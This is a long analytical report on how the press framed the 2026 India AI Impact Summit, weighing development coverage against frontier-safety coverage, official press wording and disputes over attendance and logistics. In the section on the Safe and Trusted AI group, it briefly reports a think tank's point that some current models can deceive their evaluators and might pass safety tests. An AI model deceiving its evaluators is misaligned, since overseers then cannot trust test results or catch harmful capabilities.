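# How the Press Covered the 2026 India AI Impact Summit: Development, the Global South and Frontier Safety

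## The summit series and the idea of a news frame

The Indian government hosted the India AI Impact Summit, an international meeting on artificial intelligence, from 16 to 20 February 2026 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology was in charge. The summit was the fourth in a series that began in Britain in 2023, and the first in the Global South, a loose political term for the lower- and middle-income countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. South Korea, an earlier host, is in Asia but is a high-income country. *India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a background paper from the government's Press Information Bureau, lists five days of panels, research sessions and a trade exhibition. The opening ceremony, the leaders' plenary and a round table of chief executives were all on 19 February.

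Published accounts give different dates for the summit. It officially ended on Friday 20 February, but the organisers kept the exhibition open until Saturday, as Outlook Business reported in *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes* (2026). Some official pages therefore list 16 to 21 February. The governments' joint declaration is dated 18 and 19 February in the copy from the Embassy of India in Belgrade, *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). Prime Minister Narendra Modi planned to welcome the visiting leaders on the evening of 18 February and open the summit on 19 February, according to PMIndia's *PM to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 on 19 February* (2026).

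### From safety to impact

The series began with a meeting about the dangers of AI, the AI Safety Summit, which Britain held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 for around 100 participants. *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's guide to the event, named two risks to concentrate on: misuse, for example in biological or cyber attacks, and loss of human control over advanced systems. Both were risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Frontier safety is the work and policy that aims to prevent severe harm from these models.

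At the Seoul summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, leaders named innovation and inclusivity alongside safety as related goals in the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). Companies still made safety promises. The Korea Times (2024) reported that 16 organisations had agreed not to develop highly advanced AI that humans cannot control if they could not reduce the risks.

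France called the meeting it co-chaired with India on 10 and 11 February 2025 the AI Action Summit. The French foreign ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) listed "Trust in AI" as one of five themes, alongside public services, work, culture and global governance. In *France's AI Action Summit*, Laura Caroli of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, wrote that "action" in practice meant adoption.

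India then replaced "Action" with "Impact" in the summit's name. Its stated objective was to democratise AI worldwide and bridge the "AI divide", according to the state broadcaster's *India-AI Impact Summit 2026 to be held at Bharat Mandapam* (News On AIR, 2026). Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (La Télé, 2026).

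The change in agenda was less abrupt than the summits' names suggest. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from frontier models, but it also welcomed policies to help developing countries build AI capacity. India kept "Safe and Trusted AI" as one of seven working areas in New Delhi. The summits' emphasis changed more than their topics did. The main priorities in the Paris statement, which the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published in full, include access, sustainability and work. Safety has a short paragraph near the end, mostly praising what the earlier summits had done.

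Whether this was a loss depends on what one thinks the summits are for. Shortly before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025), in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, advised governments to keep the governance of advanced AI at the core, because no other forum was devoted to the most capable systems. They worried that a wide agenda would entangle the series in broader social and regulatory debates. But they conceded that a meeting only about safety may seem too negative and obscure the technology's benefits. As a compromise, they proposed two tracks, one for advanced AI and a broader one for uses in the public interest. Journalists in New Delhi were covering an event whose purpose was already in dispute, and a story about AI in village clinics could accurately reflect what the host had set out to do.

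### What a frame is

Researchers who study such choices in the news call them frames. The much-cited definition comes from Entman (1993), in *Framing*. Robert Entman, then a communication scholar at Northwestern University, wrote that framing consists of selection and salience: a writer picks out some parts of a situation and makes them more prominent, in a way that promotes a particular understanding of it. He listed four functions:

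- defining a problem, which includes its costs and benefits;
- diagnosing causes;
- making moral judgements about the people or forces behind the problem;
- suggesting remedies.

His example was the Cold War frame in American foreign news. Reporters who used it treated certain civil wars as the problem and communist rebels as the cause. The moral judgement was "atheistic aggression", and the remedy was American support for the other side. A text can have a frame without performing all four functions, and many sentences in a news report perform none of them.

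Salience, in Entman's sense, is how noticeable, meaningful or memorable a piece of information is to an audience. Writers raise it by placing the information prominently, repeating it or linking it to familiar symbols. In a news article, the practical signs of salience are how often a topic comes up and whether it appears in the headline, the opening or far down the text. These signs are imperfect, since a reader who already worries about a topic may notice a single late mention.

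An invented case shows the four functions at work. At an imaginary summit, a health minister signs an agreement to put a company's newest AI model into 5,000 village clinics. On the same panel a scientist warns that tests have not ruled out that the model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One reporter writes:

> Five thousand village clinics will receive an AI assistant that reads chest scans and speaks eleven languages, under an agreement the health minister signed on Thursday. Most of the clinics have no doctor. The minister said it was unjust that villagers wait for tools city hospitals already have, and blamed the wait on the high price of computing power, which a few foreign firms control. She asked richer countries to pay for shared data centres. A scientist on the panel called for more safety tests.

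Another reporter, in the next seat, writes:

> An AI model about to enter 5,000 clinics might help a novice make a biological weapon, a scientist told the summit on Thursday. She said tests had not ruled out the danger, and that rival companies were releasing models faster than anyone could check them. She called it reckless to make the public carry a risk of mass death, and urged governments to require independent tests before release. The health minister said the clinics badly needed the help.

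| Function | Development frame | Catastrophic-risk frame |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem | Villagers go without diagnosis | A model might help someone kill on a large scale |
| Cause | A few firms control costly computing power | Companies compete to release models before anyone can test them |
| Moral judgement | It is unjust to make the poor wait | It is reckless to expose the public |
| Remedy | Shared data centres that richer countries pay for | Compulsory independent tests |

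A development frame presents AI mainly as a matter of growth, access, inclusion and public services. Catastrophic risk is the possibility that AI causes mass death, loss of human control or damage on a comparable scale. The invented scientist's warning is based on *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which recorded that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 after tests could not rule out that the models could give novices this kind of help.

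Both versions are accurate, and each ends with a sentence from the other side. Entman thought such a sentence does little to balance a story. He distinguished between scattering a few opposing facts through a story and challenging its dominant frame. He argued that reporters can follow the ordinary rules of objectivity and still leave most readers with one interpretation.

Entman's evidence that framing can sway people came partly from an experiment that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky reported in 1984. They asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes. When the researchers described the results as lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When they described the same options as deaths, only 22 percent chose the certain option, in which 400 people would die.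 But the subjects had only a short description to go on, whereas newspaper readers have prior beliefs and other sources. Entman also cautioned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced anybody.

### When both frames share an article

Real reports seldom separate the two frames as sharply as the invented pair does. Nolan (2026), in *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*, a long report for the business magazine Fortune, put a $200 billion investment figure in the headline. Further down, Nolan described hopes that countries outside the United States and China could share in the technology, and quoted a campaigner who complained that governments had left loss of control out of the official outcome, so labelling the article only "development" or only "safety" would leave out much of its content.

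The two frames are compatible because they often concern different questions. A government can want cheap access to AI for its hospitals and also want someone to test the models first. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for the summit, linked the two frames in a foreword to the report by Bengio and colleagues, where he wrote that for India and the Global South AI safety is closely tied to inclusion. Articles differ in which frame appears in the headline and opening, and which appears in a quotation near the end.

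Headlines can also mislead readers about an article's contents. Axios' headline *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025) is about opportunity, but in the article a union leader warned that AI would probably displace many millions of workers within five years, and the head of a nonprofit said she was confident that important safety talks were going on. Mismatches like this are why Entman objected to studies that add up positive and negative terms as if each had equal force.

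### Agenda, speech and coverage

A summit's agenda is what the organisers put in the programme and official texts, speech is what people said on or off stage, and coverage is what outlets chose to report of both. The three can differ widely, as the Paris summit shows, so one is not reliable evidence of another. According to CSIS, safety seemed to have vanished from the official documents there, and leaders played it down in their speeches. Researchers and campaigners still discussed safety, including the possibility that humans lose control of frontier models, at some of the roughly 100 side events. A reporter who stayed in the main hall and one who toured the side events could have filed opposite but accurate accounts.

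Something similar may have happened in New Delhi. The campaigner in Nolan's article was Mark Brakel, director of policy at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that had urged countries not to sign the Paris declaration. He told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that none of it reached the official outcome. Brakel has a stake in the matter, and one person's impression is weak evidence of how common such talk was. His complaint still illustrates the distinction, because he was describing a gap between what people said at the summit and what the official texts included, which arose before any editor made a decision.

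Editorial choice is only one possible reason that a topic is missing from the news. Suppose that fifty reports of an opening ceremony don't mention loss of control over AI. The reports are accurate if no speaker raised it, but if a head of government spent five minutes on it, the reporters chose to leave it out. Other cases are harder to judge, such as a warning at a side event to which few newsrooms sent a reporter. Telling these cases apart requires checking the programme and the transcripts as well as the articles.

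Reporters can still cover a topic that is missing from an event, because its absence can be news. Nolan reported one such absence by quoting Brakel. But journalists' usual habits discourage this, as Entman's account of American news before the 1991 Gulf War suggests. Political elites had tacitly agreed not to argue for negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait, so the coverage presented the choice as immediate war or sanctions with war likely later. Negotiation was not newsworthy by conventional standards, so it received no publicity and won few supporters, which left the elites under no pressure to discuss it. In this way, a topic that participants leave out of an event can remain missing from the coverage.

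### The meanings of "safety"

The word "safety" also has several meanings. Before Bletchley, the UK government acknowledged that "AI safety" had no universally agreed definition. It suggested the prevention and mitigation of physical, psychological or economic harms from AI, affecting anything from one person to the whole world. In summit reports, the word can refer to protecting children online or to preventing deepfakes (realistic AI-made images, recordings or videos of people), fraud, unreliable software or loss of human control. Bengio and colleagues covered much of this range in one volume, from scams and fake intimate images to biological weapons.

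They also noted that some of these harms are already well documented, while others are more uncertain but could be severe. This gives reporters a professional reason to cover fraud, whose victims they can interview, rather than a catastrophe that has not happened.

Fortune's article shows how broadly the word "safety" can be used. Under a heading about "safety commitments", Nolan described AI companies' voluntary promises to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their systems and to improve testing in languages and cultures that the industry has neglected. Both may be useful, and the second could make a medical chatbot less likely to mislead a Tamil speaker, but neither is a measure against mass death or loss of control. A search for "safety" would still find this passage, and would miss a story about an engineered virus if it didn't contain the word.

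## What the organisers told reporters the summit was about

Before the India AI Impact Summit opened, the Indian government explained the summit's purpose to reporters, most fully in its *Background Note*, under the slogan "A Time for Impact". The organisers argued that governments had issued plenty of principles on AI, through the G20 group of large economies, the United Nations, an African declaration and other initiatives, but that little had changed in practice. A few countries and companies still held most of the computing power, data and skill, so AI systems reflected those places' languages and needs. The organisers wanted this summit to move from political statements to visible results. They thought developing countries had an unusual amount to gain, because AI might let them skip stages of development that richer countries had gone through. The note's introduction names disrupted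 employment, bias and rising energy use as harms.

The organisers built the programme around three "sutras", a Sanskrit word they glossed as guiding principles or threads. "People" meant AI that respects cultural diversity and leaves nobody behind. "Planet" covered both the resources AI consumes and its uses in climate and environmental work. "Progress" meant spreading the economic benefits, partly by widening access to data, computing power and models. Seven working groups of governments and international organisations, called "chakras" or centres of energy, came under the sutras. The table lists the task the organisers gave each group and the group's output as it appears in the declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

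| Working group | Task | Main output |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human Capital | AI literacy, skills and help for workers whose jobs change | Principles for reskilling; a workforce playbook |
| Inclusion for Social Empowerment | AI that works across languages, cultures, genders and disabilities | A platform for exchanging practices |
| Safe and Trusted AI | Wider access to tools for testing and overseeing AI | The Trusted AI Commons; a guidance note |
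| Resilience, Innovation, and Efficiency | AI that needs less energy and runs in poor conditions | Guiding principles; an infrastructure playbook |
| Science | Research collaboration and fairer access to AI for scientists | A network of AI for science institutions |
| Democratizing AI Resources | Affordable computing power, data and models | The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI |
| AI for Economic Growth and Social Good | Copying successful uses from one country to another | The Global AI Impact Commons |

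None of the summit's outputs is binding, and countries could choose which to endorse. CPPR's *India AI Summit*, an assessment from an Indian think tank, credits this opt-in design with involving nearly 100 countries without requiring them all to accept a single text. The design also left individual items with little support. For instance, 24 countries endorsed the reskilling principles and 22 signed the charter.

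The organisers also emphasised the location. They wanted to amplify the voice of the Global South, and in the background note they accurately described the meeting as the first global AI summit "of this series" to take place there. The India AI Impact Summit's *About the Summit*, a page on the event's website, omits the qualifier and calls the meeting the "first-ever global AI summit" in the Global South. The Press Information Bureau's *Seven Chakras of the India–AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026), a government backgrounder issued on 8 February, also omits it. The wider claim is doubtful, because *About the Summit* itself lists the Global AI Summit on Africa among the earlier meetings that India was building on.

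### The Safe and Trusted AI group

The Safe and Trusted AI group was the most likely part of the programme to cover catastrophic risk, but the organisers' brief for it was mostly about unequal access to software that audits algorithms, detects bias, protects privacy or tests a system before release. Many countries in the Global South lack these tools, and their regulators may lack the capacity to use them. The organisers feared that only technologically advanced places would be able to check AI systems. They were also wary of relying on regulation alone, which they thought might stifle innovation.

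The brief does not mention biological weapons, large cyber attacks or loss of human control. The organisers did not ask the group to take up these severe frontier risks, but it could have done so under the brief, since a team can test a model for dangerous capabilities before release just as it can test for bias.

The Press Information Bureau's summary was even further from the concerns of the Bletchley summit. It mentioned a planned national AI safety institute and 13 projects on matters such as bias and transparency, but it also listed Mission Digital ShramSetu, a proposal to make AI affordable for informal workers, among India's efforts for "safe and accountable AI". The bureau ended by telling reporters that the group "reinforces national priorities of inclusion, growth and digital sovereignty".

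In June, Nidhi Singh of the think tank Carnegie India interviewed Balaraman Ravindran about what the group had produced, for *Did India's AI Summit Get Safety Right?* (Singh and Ravindran, 2026). Ravindran, a computer scientist at the engineering university IIT Madras, had chaired the group, with co-chairs from Brazil and Japan. He described the Trusted AI Commons as a repository of benchmarks, testing methods and good practice, chiefly for places that want to deploy AI with few resources. The group had not raised enough money for the Commons to develop its own tests. The guidance note lists issues that a national AI policy should address and leaves the answers to each country. Twenty-two countries endorsed it, and Ravindran thought almost none of them would have endorsed a prescriptive version.

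Singh suggested to him that some Western coverage had wrongly portrayed the summit as a retreat from safety. Ravindran agreed, and added that journalists "pick whatever works for them". By his estimate, more than 60 percent of the events dealt with access, safety, cross-border collaboration and related matters. That category is too broad to settle the argument, because a panel on cheap computing power would count towards it. Carnegie's written summary of the interview has "trust" where the transcript has "access", which makes the figure look like better evidence about safety than it is. (Software produced the transcript, so the slip could be there instead.)

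Before the summit, the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, had objected to treating safety as one of seven themes, arguing that the other six depend on it. It also noted that some current models can deceive their evaluators, so a more capable and more harmful model might pass a national safety test. A repository of tests would give more countries access to them but would not make them harder to fool.

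### Modi's address

In his inaugural address on 19 February, Modi put the organisers' argument into phrases short enough for headlines. According to the English text on the prime minister's website (PMINDIA, 2026), he compared AI with the invention of writing and wireless signals. He presented India's vision as MANAV, a word meaning "human", and said its letters stood for moral and ethical systems, accountable governance, national sovereignty, accessible and inclusive AI, and valid and legitimate AI. He said AI had to become a means of inclusion, especially across the Global South. Some countries and companies treated AI as a strategic asset to develop in secret, he said, whereas India wanted open code and shared benefits. In Entman's terms, Modi framed exclusion as the problem, monopoly and secrecy as the causes, and sharing as the remedy.

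Modi warned that deepfakes were destabilising open societies and proposed authenticity labels for digital content, like the nutrition labels on food. He asked for more vigilance about children's safety. He also compared AI with nuclear power, which has been both destructive and useful, and wanted people to keep control of AI.

The nuclear comparison and the remark about command came close to the subject of catastrophic risk, but he did not develop either. He illustrated human command with GPS, which suggests a route and leaves the decision to the driver. This example does not raise the risk that a system will resist being switched off. He also did not mention engineered pathogens or AI systems that escape their operators, so reporters who left them out were not omitting anything he said.

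Modi said that some people see fear in AI and talk only of that, while others see fortune, and that India sees fortune. This division hardly accounts for people who expect great benefits and also fear a disaster. His minister Vaishnaw was more even-handed. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* reports that he called for collective solutions to the risks as well as honest use of the benefits.

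### How official wording reaches a news report

An information subsidy is ready-made material, such as a press release or a briefing, that makes a source's account quick and easy for reporters to use. It would, for example, save time for a reporter whose editor wants 600 words on the seven working groups by the evening.

1. To report the story independently, a journalist would have to find the groups' papers, telephone some members and ask outsiders whether the plan is any good.
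2. The press office has already done part of this work. Its backgrounder opens with key points, describes each group in a line or two and supplies figures and a conclusion.
3. The journalist can rearrange this material and file within the hour. If a news agency distributes the result, editors at other papers save even more time.
4. The government's choice of facts travels with the text. Anything it left out still costs a day's reporting, so few people go and get it.

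Copy of this kind can be accurate and useful, and readers needed an explanation of what a chakra was. It becomes a problem when reporters leave out the attribution. If an article says "the summit strengthens India's role" without adding "the government said", it presents the government's claim as fact.

In its backgrounder of 8 February, the press office wrote that the summit "strengthens India's role as a key platform for shaping the global AI agenda". The Free Press Journal's *‘India AI Impact Summit 2026’ To Focus On 7 Chakras* and The Hitavada's *‘India-AI Impact Summit’ to focus on 7 Chakras for real-world applications* both printed that sentence as plain description, without attribution. Both papers credited a neighbouring passage, about India's aim of shaping global AI norms, to "the statement". The two articles are so alike that they probably share an agency source, but only The Free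 Press Journal also credited the explanation of the sutras to the statement.

The broadcaster NDTV stayed closer to the original. Its article *What Are 7 Chakras Of India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) opens with the press bureau's line about more than 100 countries "engaging through the Seven Chakra or Working Groups". The article gives no source for the line and repeats the bureau's error of writing "Chakra" instead of "Chakras".

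Reporters did less harm by borrowing another phrase. In December 2025 the Press Information Bureau (2025) announced a preparatory meeting in Chennai and described the summit as "Being hosted in the Global South for the first time". An agency story in Lokmat Times, *IIT Madras, IndiaAI Mission to host global conclave*, repeated the words as fact, although it attributed the aim of the meeting to the ministry. The claim hardly needed attribution, because it is true of this series of summits and anyone can check it.

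The third phrase dates from the day of Modi's speech, when PMINDIA (2026) published a press summary that attributes to him the line "In AI, India sees opportunity and the blueprint of tomorrow". The English text of the address has no such sentence. The nearest passage is the one about fortune and fear, in which he also said that India sees the future in AI, so the line may be a free translation or a press officer's rewording. By 12:53 that afternoon the Free Press Journal had quoted it in a headline, *'In AI, India Sees Opportunity And The Blueprint Of Tomorrow'* (Dowerah, 2026). Readers can tell from the quotation marks that the words are official, but not that the contrast with fear has been dropped. The article's opening sentence calls the speech "a visionary roadmap" in the reporter's own voice.

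Other outlets handled the speech in different ways:

- Business Today's *PM Modi presents MANAV Vision at the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) has "He said" in front of the claim that MANAV would serve human welfare.
- The technology site CIOL (2026) quoted and attributed his description of the event as the world's biggest AI summit.
- The Week's *PM Modi unveils ‘MANAV’ vision, a human‑first, shared AI future* (2026) has the praise in the headline, as description.
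- The Quint (2026) did both. It attributed to Modi the claim that India was leading the AI revolution, but wrote that he was "highlighting India's leadership", a verb that treats the leadership as settled.

Outside India, Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) put the official adjectives in quotation marks and noted the lack of binding steps in the same headline. A few examples are not enough to show that foreign reporters were generally more careful.

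The official contrast between risk and impact continued to appear after the summit. Six weeks later, *Strategic outcomes of the India AI Summit* (2026), an article in the Indian weekly Organiser, described the move from a "risk" framing to an "impact" framing without attributing it to officials. ISAS (2026), a South Asia research institute at the National University of Singapore, wrote that India sought to move the conversation away from "a narrow 'AI safety' lens", but did not make clear whether "narrow" was India's judgement or its own.

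### National promotion and the case for development

Much of this was arguably national promotion, partly for an audience at home, and the government's own papers support that view. In its summary of Modi's speech, PMINDIA gave the summit's aim as "to position India as a leader in the field of AI". The press office filled its account of the seven international groups with Indian schemes, among them a chatbot that answers farmers' questions in 11 regional languages. It gave large sums in lakhs and crores, Indian units that most foreigners do not use. According to the India AI Impact Summit's *AI for Economic Growth & Social Good Working Group* page, a state technology agency held an event in the northern city of Dehradun to make citizens aware of the coming summit. The page also lists preparatory events in London, Nairobi and Barcelona, so the campaign was not only domestic.

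The organisers probably said less about AI's dangers because the government was trying to attract investors. Four days before Modi spoke, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) summed up India's domestic policy as favouring "innovation over restraint".

The organisers' argument could be good even if the government had a self-interested reason for making it. They said access is an international problem because a country without chips, data or models in its own languages cannot obtain them by passing a law. Access also affects safety, since a regulator with no testing tools has to take a foreign company's word. Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, concluded that development should be central to global AI cooperation in its own right, and need not wait until governments have dealt with safety. Chandrasekhar and Ávila (2026),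 in *What the India AI Summit Leader's Declaration Means*, were less impressed by the new emphasis, noting that countries in the Global South were still offering their resources, land and populations to help others scale up AI.

Ravindran defended this order of priorities most bluntly. He told Singh that where people lack basic health care and schooling, it is wrong to open the conversation with a 0.0001 percent existential risk. He offered the number as a figure of speech and gave no argument for it, but his point depends on the risk being very small. Someone who puts it at several percent would want it near the top of the agenda in Delhi too, because a global catastrophe would also kill Indians.

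A critic could also use the organisers' list of earlier initiatives to argue against them. The G20, UN and African texts suggest that development already had several forums, while Velasco and colleagues had pointed out that advanced AI had only this one.

By June, Ravindran was describing frontier risk as a problem of access. New models could find and exploit software weaknesses on their own, which he called alarming for anyone complacent but not catastrophic if people patched their systems quickly. He told Singh that India would have to rely on foreign models for that work because its own developers had not focused on such capabilities at the beginning. Two countries controlled the most capable systems, and he thought India should try to join them.

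## Event reports on leaders, crowds and controversies

Much of the week's coverage was about who attended, how long the queues were and what went wrong, which reporters in New Delhi could see for themselves. This coverage competed with the organisers' prepared message.

### Who came

Two days before the summit, India's foreign ministry listed 20 foreign leaders who planned to attend, in *World Leaders at the India-AI Impact Summit 2026* (High Commission of India, Colombo, 2026). The list included President Emmanuel Macron of France and President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva of Brazil. Both posed with Modi for the leaders' group photograph on 19 February, according to a report from the Indian news agency ANI in LatestLY (2026). António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, and Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, also attended, the African outlet Capital FM reported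 in *Modi hosts global leaders as India AI Impact Summit opens*.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sundar Pichai of Google shared a stage with Modi. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, was also in Delhi. *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (Jett and Perlo, 2026), an NBC News report, includes a photograph of him embracing Macron.

The United States and China sent less senior officials. Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science and technology office, led the American delegation, which also included two under secretaries and the ambassador, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Vice President JD Vance had spoken at the Paris summit a year earlier. China sent Chen Jiachang, a vice minister of science and technology, who addressed the plenary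 on 19 February, according to I-AIIG (2026), an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University. Britain sent its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, and its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Britain had started the summit series with warnings about losing control of AI, but this time the UK government (2026) said it would champion the ways AI can "supercharge growth" and create jobs.

Two prominent speakers withdrew. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, announced on the Saturday before the summit that its chief executive, Jensen Huang, could not travel because of "unforeseen circumstances", Deccan Chronicle reported in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Cancels Visit to India AI Impact Summit*. The newspaper also reported that the company sent a delegation led by Jay Puri, an executive vice-president. A regional manager later said Huang was ill, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside India's AI Impact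 Summit*.

Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, pulled out a few hours before his keynote on 19 February. His foundation said it wanted the focus to stay on the summit's "key priorities". Weeks earlier, the US Justice Department had released emails about contacts between foundation staff and Jeffrey Epstein, the late financier and convicted sex offender. Gates has said that he met Epstein only to discuss charity and that doing so was an error of judgement. The foundation did not give the emails as its reason, and the Reuters story that KSL ran as *Bill Gates pulls out of India AI summit amid Epstein scrutiny* linked the two events only with the word "amid". The Independent's *Bill Gates drops out of landmark India AI summit* noted that opposition parties had already attacked Modi's government for inviting him.

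### Counting leaders, countries and visitors

Official and press counts of the leaders range from 20 to 22. PMIndia promised "more than 20 Heads of State and Government", while StratNews Global's *New Delhi Rolls Out Red Carpet For Largest Global Meet On AI* (2026) put the number at 22. The foreign ministry more accurately called its 20 names "leaders", since three were vice-presidents (of Bolivia, Guyana and Seychelles) and two were heirs to a throne (in Liechtenstein and Abu Dhabi). That leaves 15 visiting presidents and prime ministers. The count rises to 16 if it includes Liechtenstein's Prince Alois, who carries out his father's duties as head of state.

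The foreign ministry expected ministerial delegations from more than 45 countries, whereas PMIndia expected around 60 individual ministers and vice ministers. The figures differ because a country could send more than one of them.

PMIndia also expected more than 500 "Global AI Leaders". It counted 400 chief technology officers, company vice-presidents and philanthropists among them, so the term covered many people whom few readers would recognise. Other publications soon reported these forecasts as actual attendance. Capital FM wrote that the summit "has drawn" more than 20 heads of state, 60 ministers and 500 AI leaders. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) printed the same three figures among its highlights in March.

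The reported number of countries ranges from "over 80" in Nolan's report to more than 110 in Oneindia's *AI Impact Summit 2026 Oversubscribed* (2026). Nolan may have been counting endorsers of the declaration, since she reported that 88 countries and organisations endorsed it. A country can send delegates without endorsing the declaration, which would explain why the organisers' figure is higher.

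The visitor figures vary most:

- About 250,000 people had registered before the summit, according to Jett and Perlo.
- Oneindia reported more than 300,000 registrations by the time the organisers stopped accepting new ones.
- Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister in charge, said that more than 500,000 visitors had seen the exhibition, as News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 concludes with strong global endorsement* (2026) reported.
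- The government's Digital India website later gave about 600,000 attendees in person, and more than 900,000 views of the online streams.

Reported attendance of 500,000 probably exceeds the 300,000 registrations because it counts entries, so somebody who came on three days counts three times. Shaastra's *Scaling the summit* (2026), an article in the magazine of IIT Madras, gives the total as more than 500,000 "footfalls" over six days. This fits Vaishnaw's first-day figure of more than 70,000, because six such days would make 420,000 entries. Part of the rise to 600,000 may come from the extra Saturday, since Vaishnaw gave his total on Friday. Although the words "visitors" and "attendees" suggest a count of individuals, nobody seems to have published one.

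### Attendance as evidence of India's standing

Officials were already treating the guest list as an achievement before the summit began. In December 2025, IndBiz, the government's business promotion site, wrote in *PM Modi to inaugurate India AI Impact Summit 2026 in New Delhi* (2025) that American and Chinese participation "highlights the event's global significance". India's consul general in Shanghai described China's decision to attend as a sign of "growing positive momentum" between the two countries, according to NDTV.

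During the week, Firstpost's *AI Summit Delhi 2026* (2026) quoted Modi in its headline as saying that "the who's who of AI world are here". The Tribune reported that Vaishnaw told reporters at the close that the summit was a "strong vote of global confidence" in India's technological leadership and that practically every major AI company had taken part. In a closing feature, the press office drew a similar conclusion from the exhibition's thirteen foreign pavilions and described India as "both host and heavyweight" (PIB, 2026). IANS's *PM Modi highlights success of AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported that Modi then promoted an article by another minister, Hardeep Singh Puri, that cited the numbers of leaders and countries and called the summit the largest conference of its kind ever held in the Global South.

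Jett and Perlo read the same guest list more sceptically, noting that neither of the two biggest AI powers had sent its head of state and that China's absence at that level coincided with the Lunar New Year. Attendees told them the summit was open to far more visitors than earlier ones but had fewer senior policymakers. In *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, an article from the training company DeepLearning.AI, one participant called Chinese participation "almost nonexistent". That could be true even though a vice minister addressed the plenary, because a government can send an official while its researchers and companies stay home for the holiday.

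The attendance of presidents and chief executives is some evidence of India's standing in AI, since their time is limited. But it mainly shows that India is a large market and a useful diplomatic partner, which was not in doubt. A chief executive who was opening an office in India would have come whether or not the country led in AI.

### The opening day

Around midday on Monday 16 February, security staff cleared the exhibition building for a visit by Modi, and the gates stayed shut until about 6 p.m., according to Nolan. Exhibitors left in a hurry without their belongings. Dhananjay Yadav, whose company NeoSapien makes wearable AI devices, said someone stole his display models while he was outside. The police later found them with the help of security cameras. Maitreya Wagh, a co-founder of the voice AI company Bolna, could not reach his stand and joked online about setting up a small one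 in a café. Reuters reported these scenes and the queues in a story that the Pakistani newspaper The Express Tribune published as *India's AI Summit opening in New Delhi marred by long queues, confusion* (2026).

Journalists were among those affected. Some spent much of the day finding out which pass they needed, and others had nowhere to sit and write. This probably increased coverage of the problems, since reporters who could not get into a panel could still describe the queue outside it.

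Vaishnaw apologised on Tuesday to anyone who had faced problems. In the same remarks he called the response "phenomenal" and the organisation "very smooth now", the Indian trade magazine Voice&Data (2026) reported. Mallikarjun Kharge, president of Congress, the main opposition party, accused the government of mismanagement and of embarrassing the country, according to Outlook India's *Ashwini Vaishnaw Apologises for AI Summit Troubles*.

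Accounts from that Monday differ sharply. The state broadcaster News On AIR (2026) published a report at 3.12 p.m., when the gates were still shut by Nolan's timing, that named the leaders due to attend and explained the three sutras. Reuters wrote that the lapses "threatened to overshadow" the government's message about its technological prowess. The Independent's *India's flagship AI summit descends into chaos amid long queues* focused more on blocked gates than on geopolitics in its account of the first day. The German broadcaster DW also reported the confusion, but its article, *India kicks off AI Impact Summit amid rising safety concerns* (Hubenko and Kapoor, 2026), put safety in the headline and covered jobs, child protection and deepfakes.

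Coverage differed more sharply between the state broadcaster and everyone else than between Indian and foreign outlets. The Wire, an Indian news site, described VIPs whizzing past long queues. An opening-day article in Voice&Data argued that a country hoping to show its competence in AI also had to show competence in logistics, though it praised the substance of the sessions. Some private Indian outlets were kinder, such as NewsX (2026), which acknowledged the first-day problems but treated the crowds as proof that AI had "captured public imagination".

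### The robot dog

Galgotias University, a private institution near Delhi, had a four-legged robot on its stand. South First (2026) reported that a professor told the state television channel DD News that it was called Orion and that the university's own centre had developed it. Viewers soon recognised it as the Go2, made by the Chinese company Unitree and sold online in India for 200,000 to 300,000 rupees. The university at first dismissed the criticism as "propaganda", according to NDTV's *'These Robot Dogs Are Chinese, Not Indian'*. On Wednesday the organisers told the university to leave. It then apologised and said its representative had not known where the robot came from, as The Tribune's *Galgotias made to exit AI summit over robodog* reported.

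S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at the IT ministry, said the government did not want such exhibits, and his colleague Abhishek Singh said the row should not overshadow the other exhibitors' efforts, according to The Pioneer's *Robot dog claim at AI summit triggers storm*. The Congress party said Modi's government had made India a "laughing stock". According to Jett and Perlo, the party also pointed to the IT minister, who had shared the false report online and then deleted it.

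Headline writers also differed on whom to embarrass. NDTV's headline described Galgotias as "thrown out", which presented the university as the offender. Fortune published an Associated Press story by Roy (2026) as *India's AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display*, which made it an embarrassment for the whole country. Mark Hallam of DW joked that someone else had, for once, appropriated China's intellectual property.

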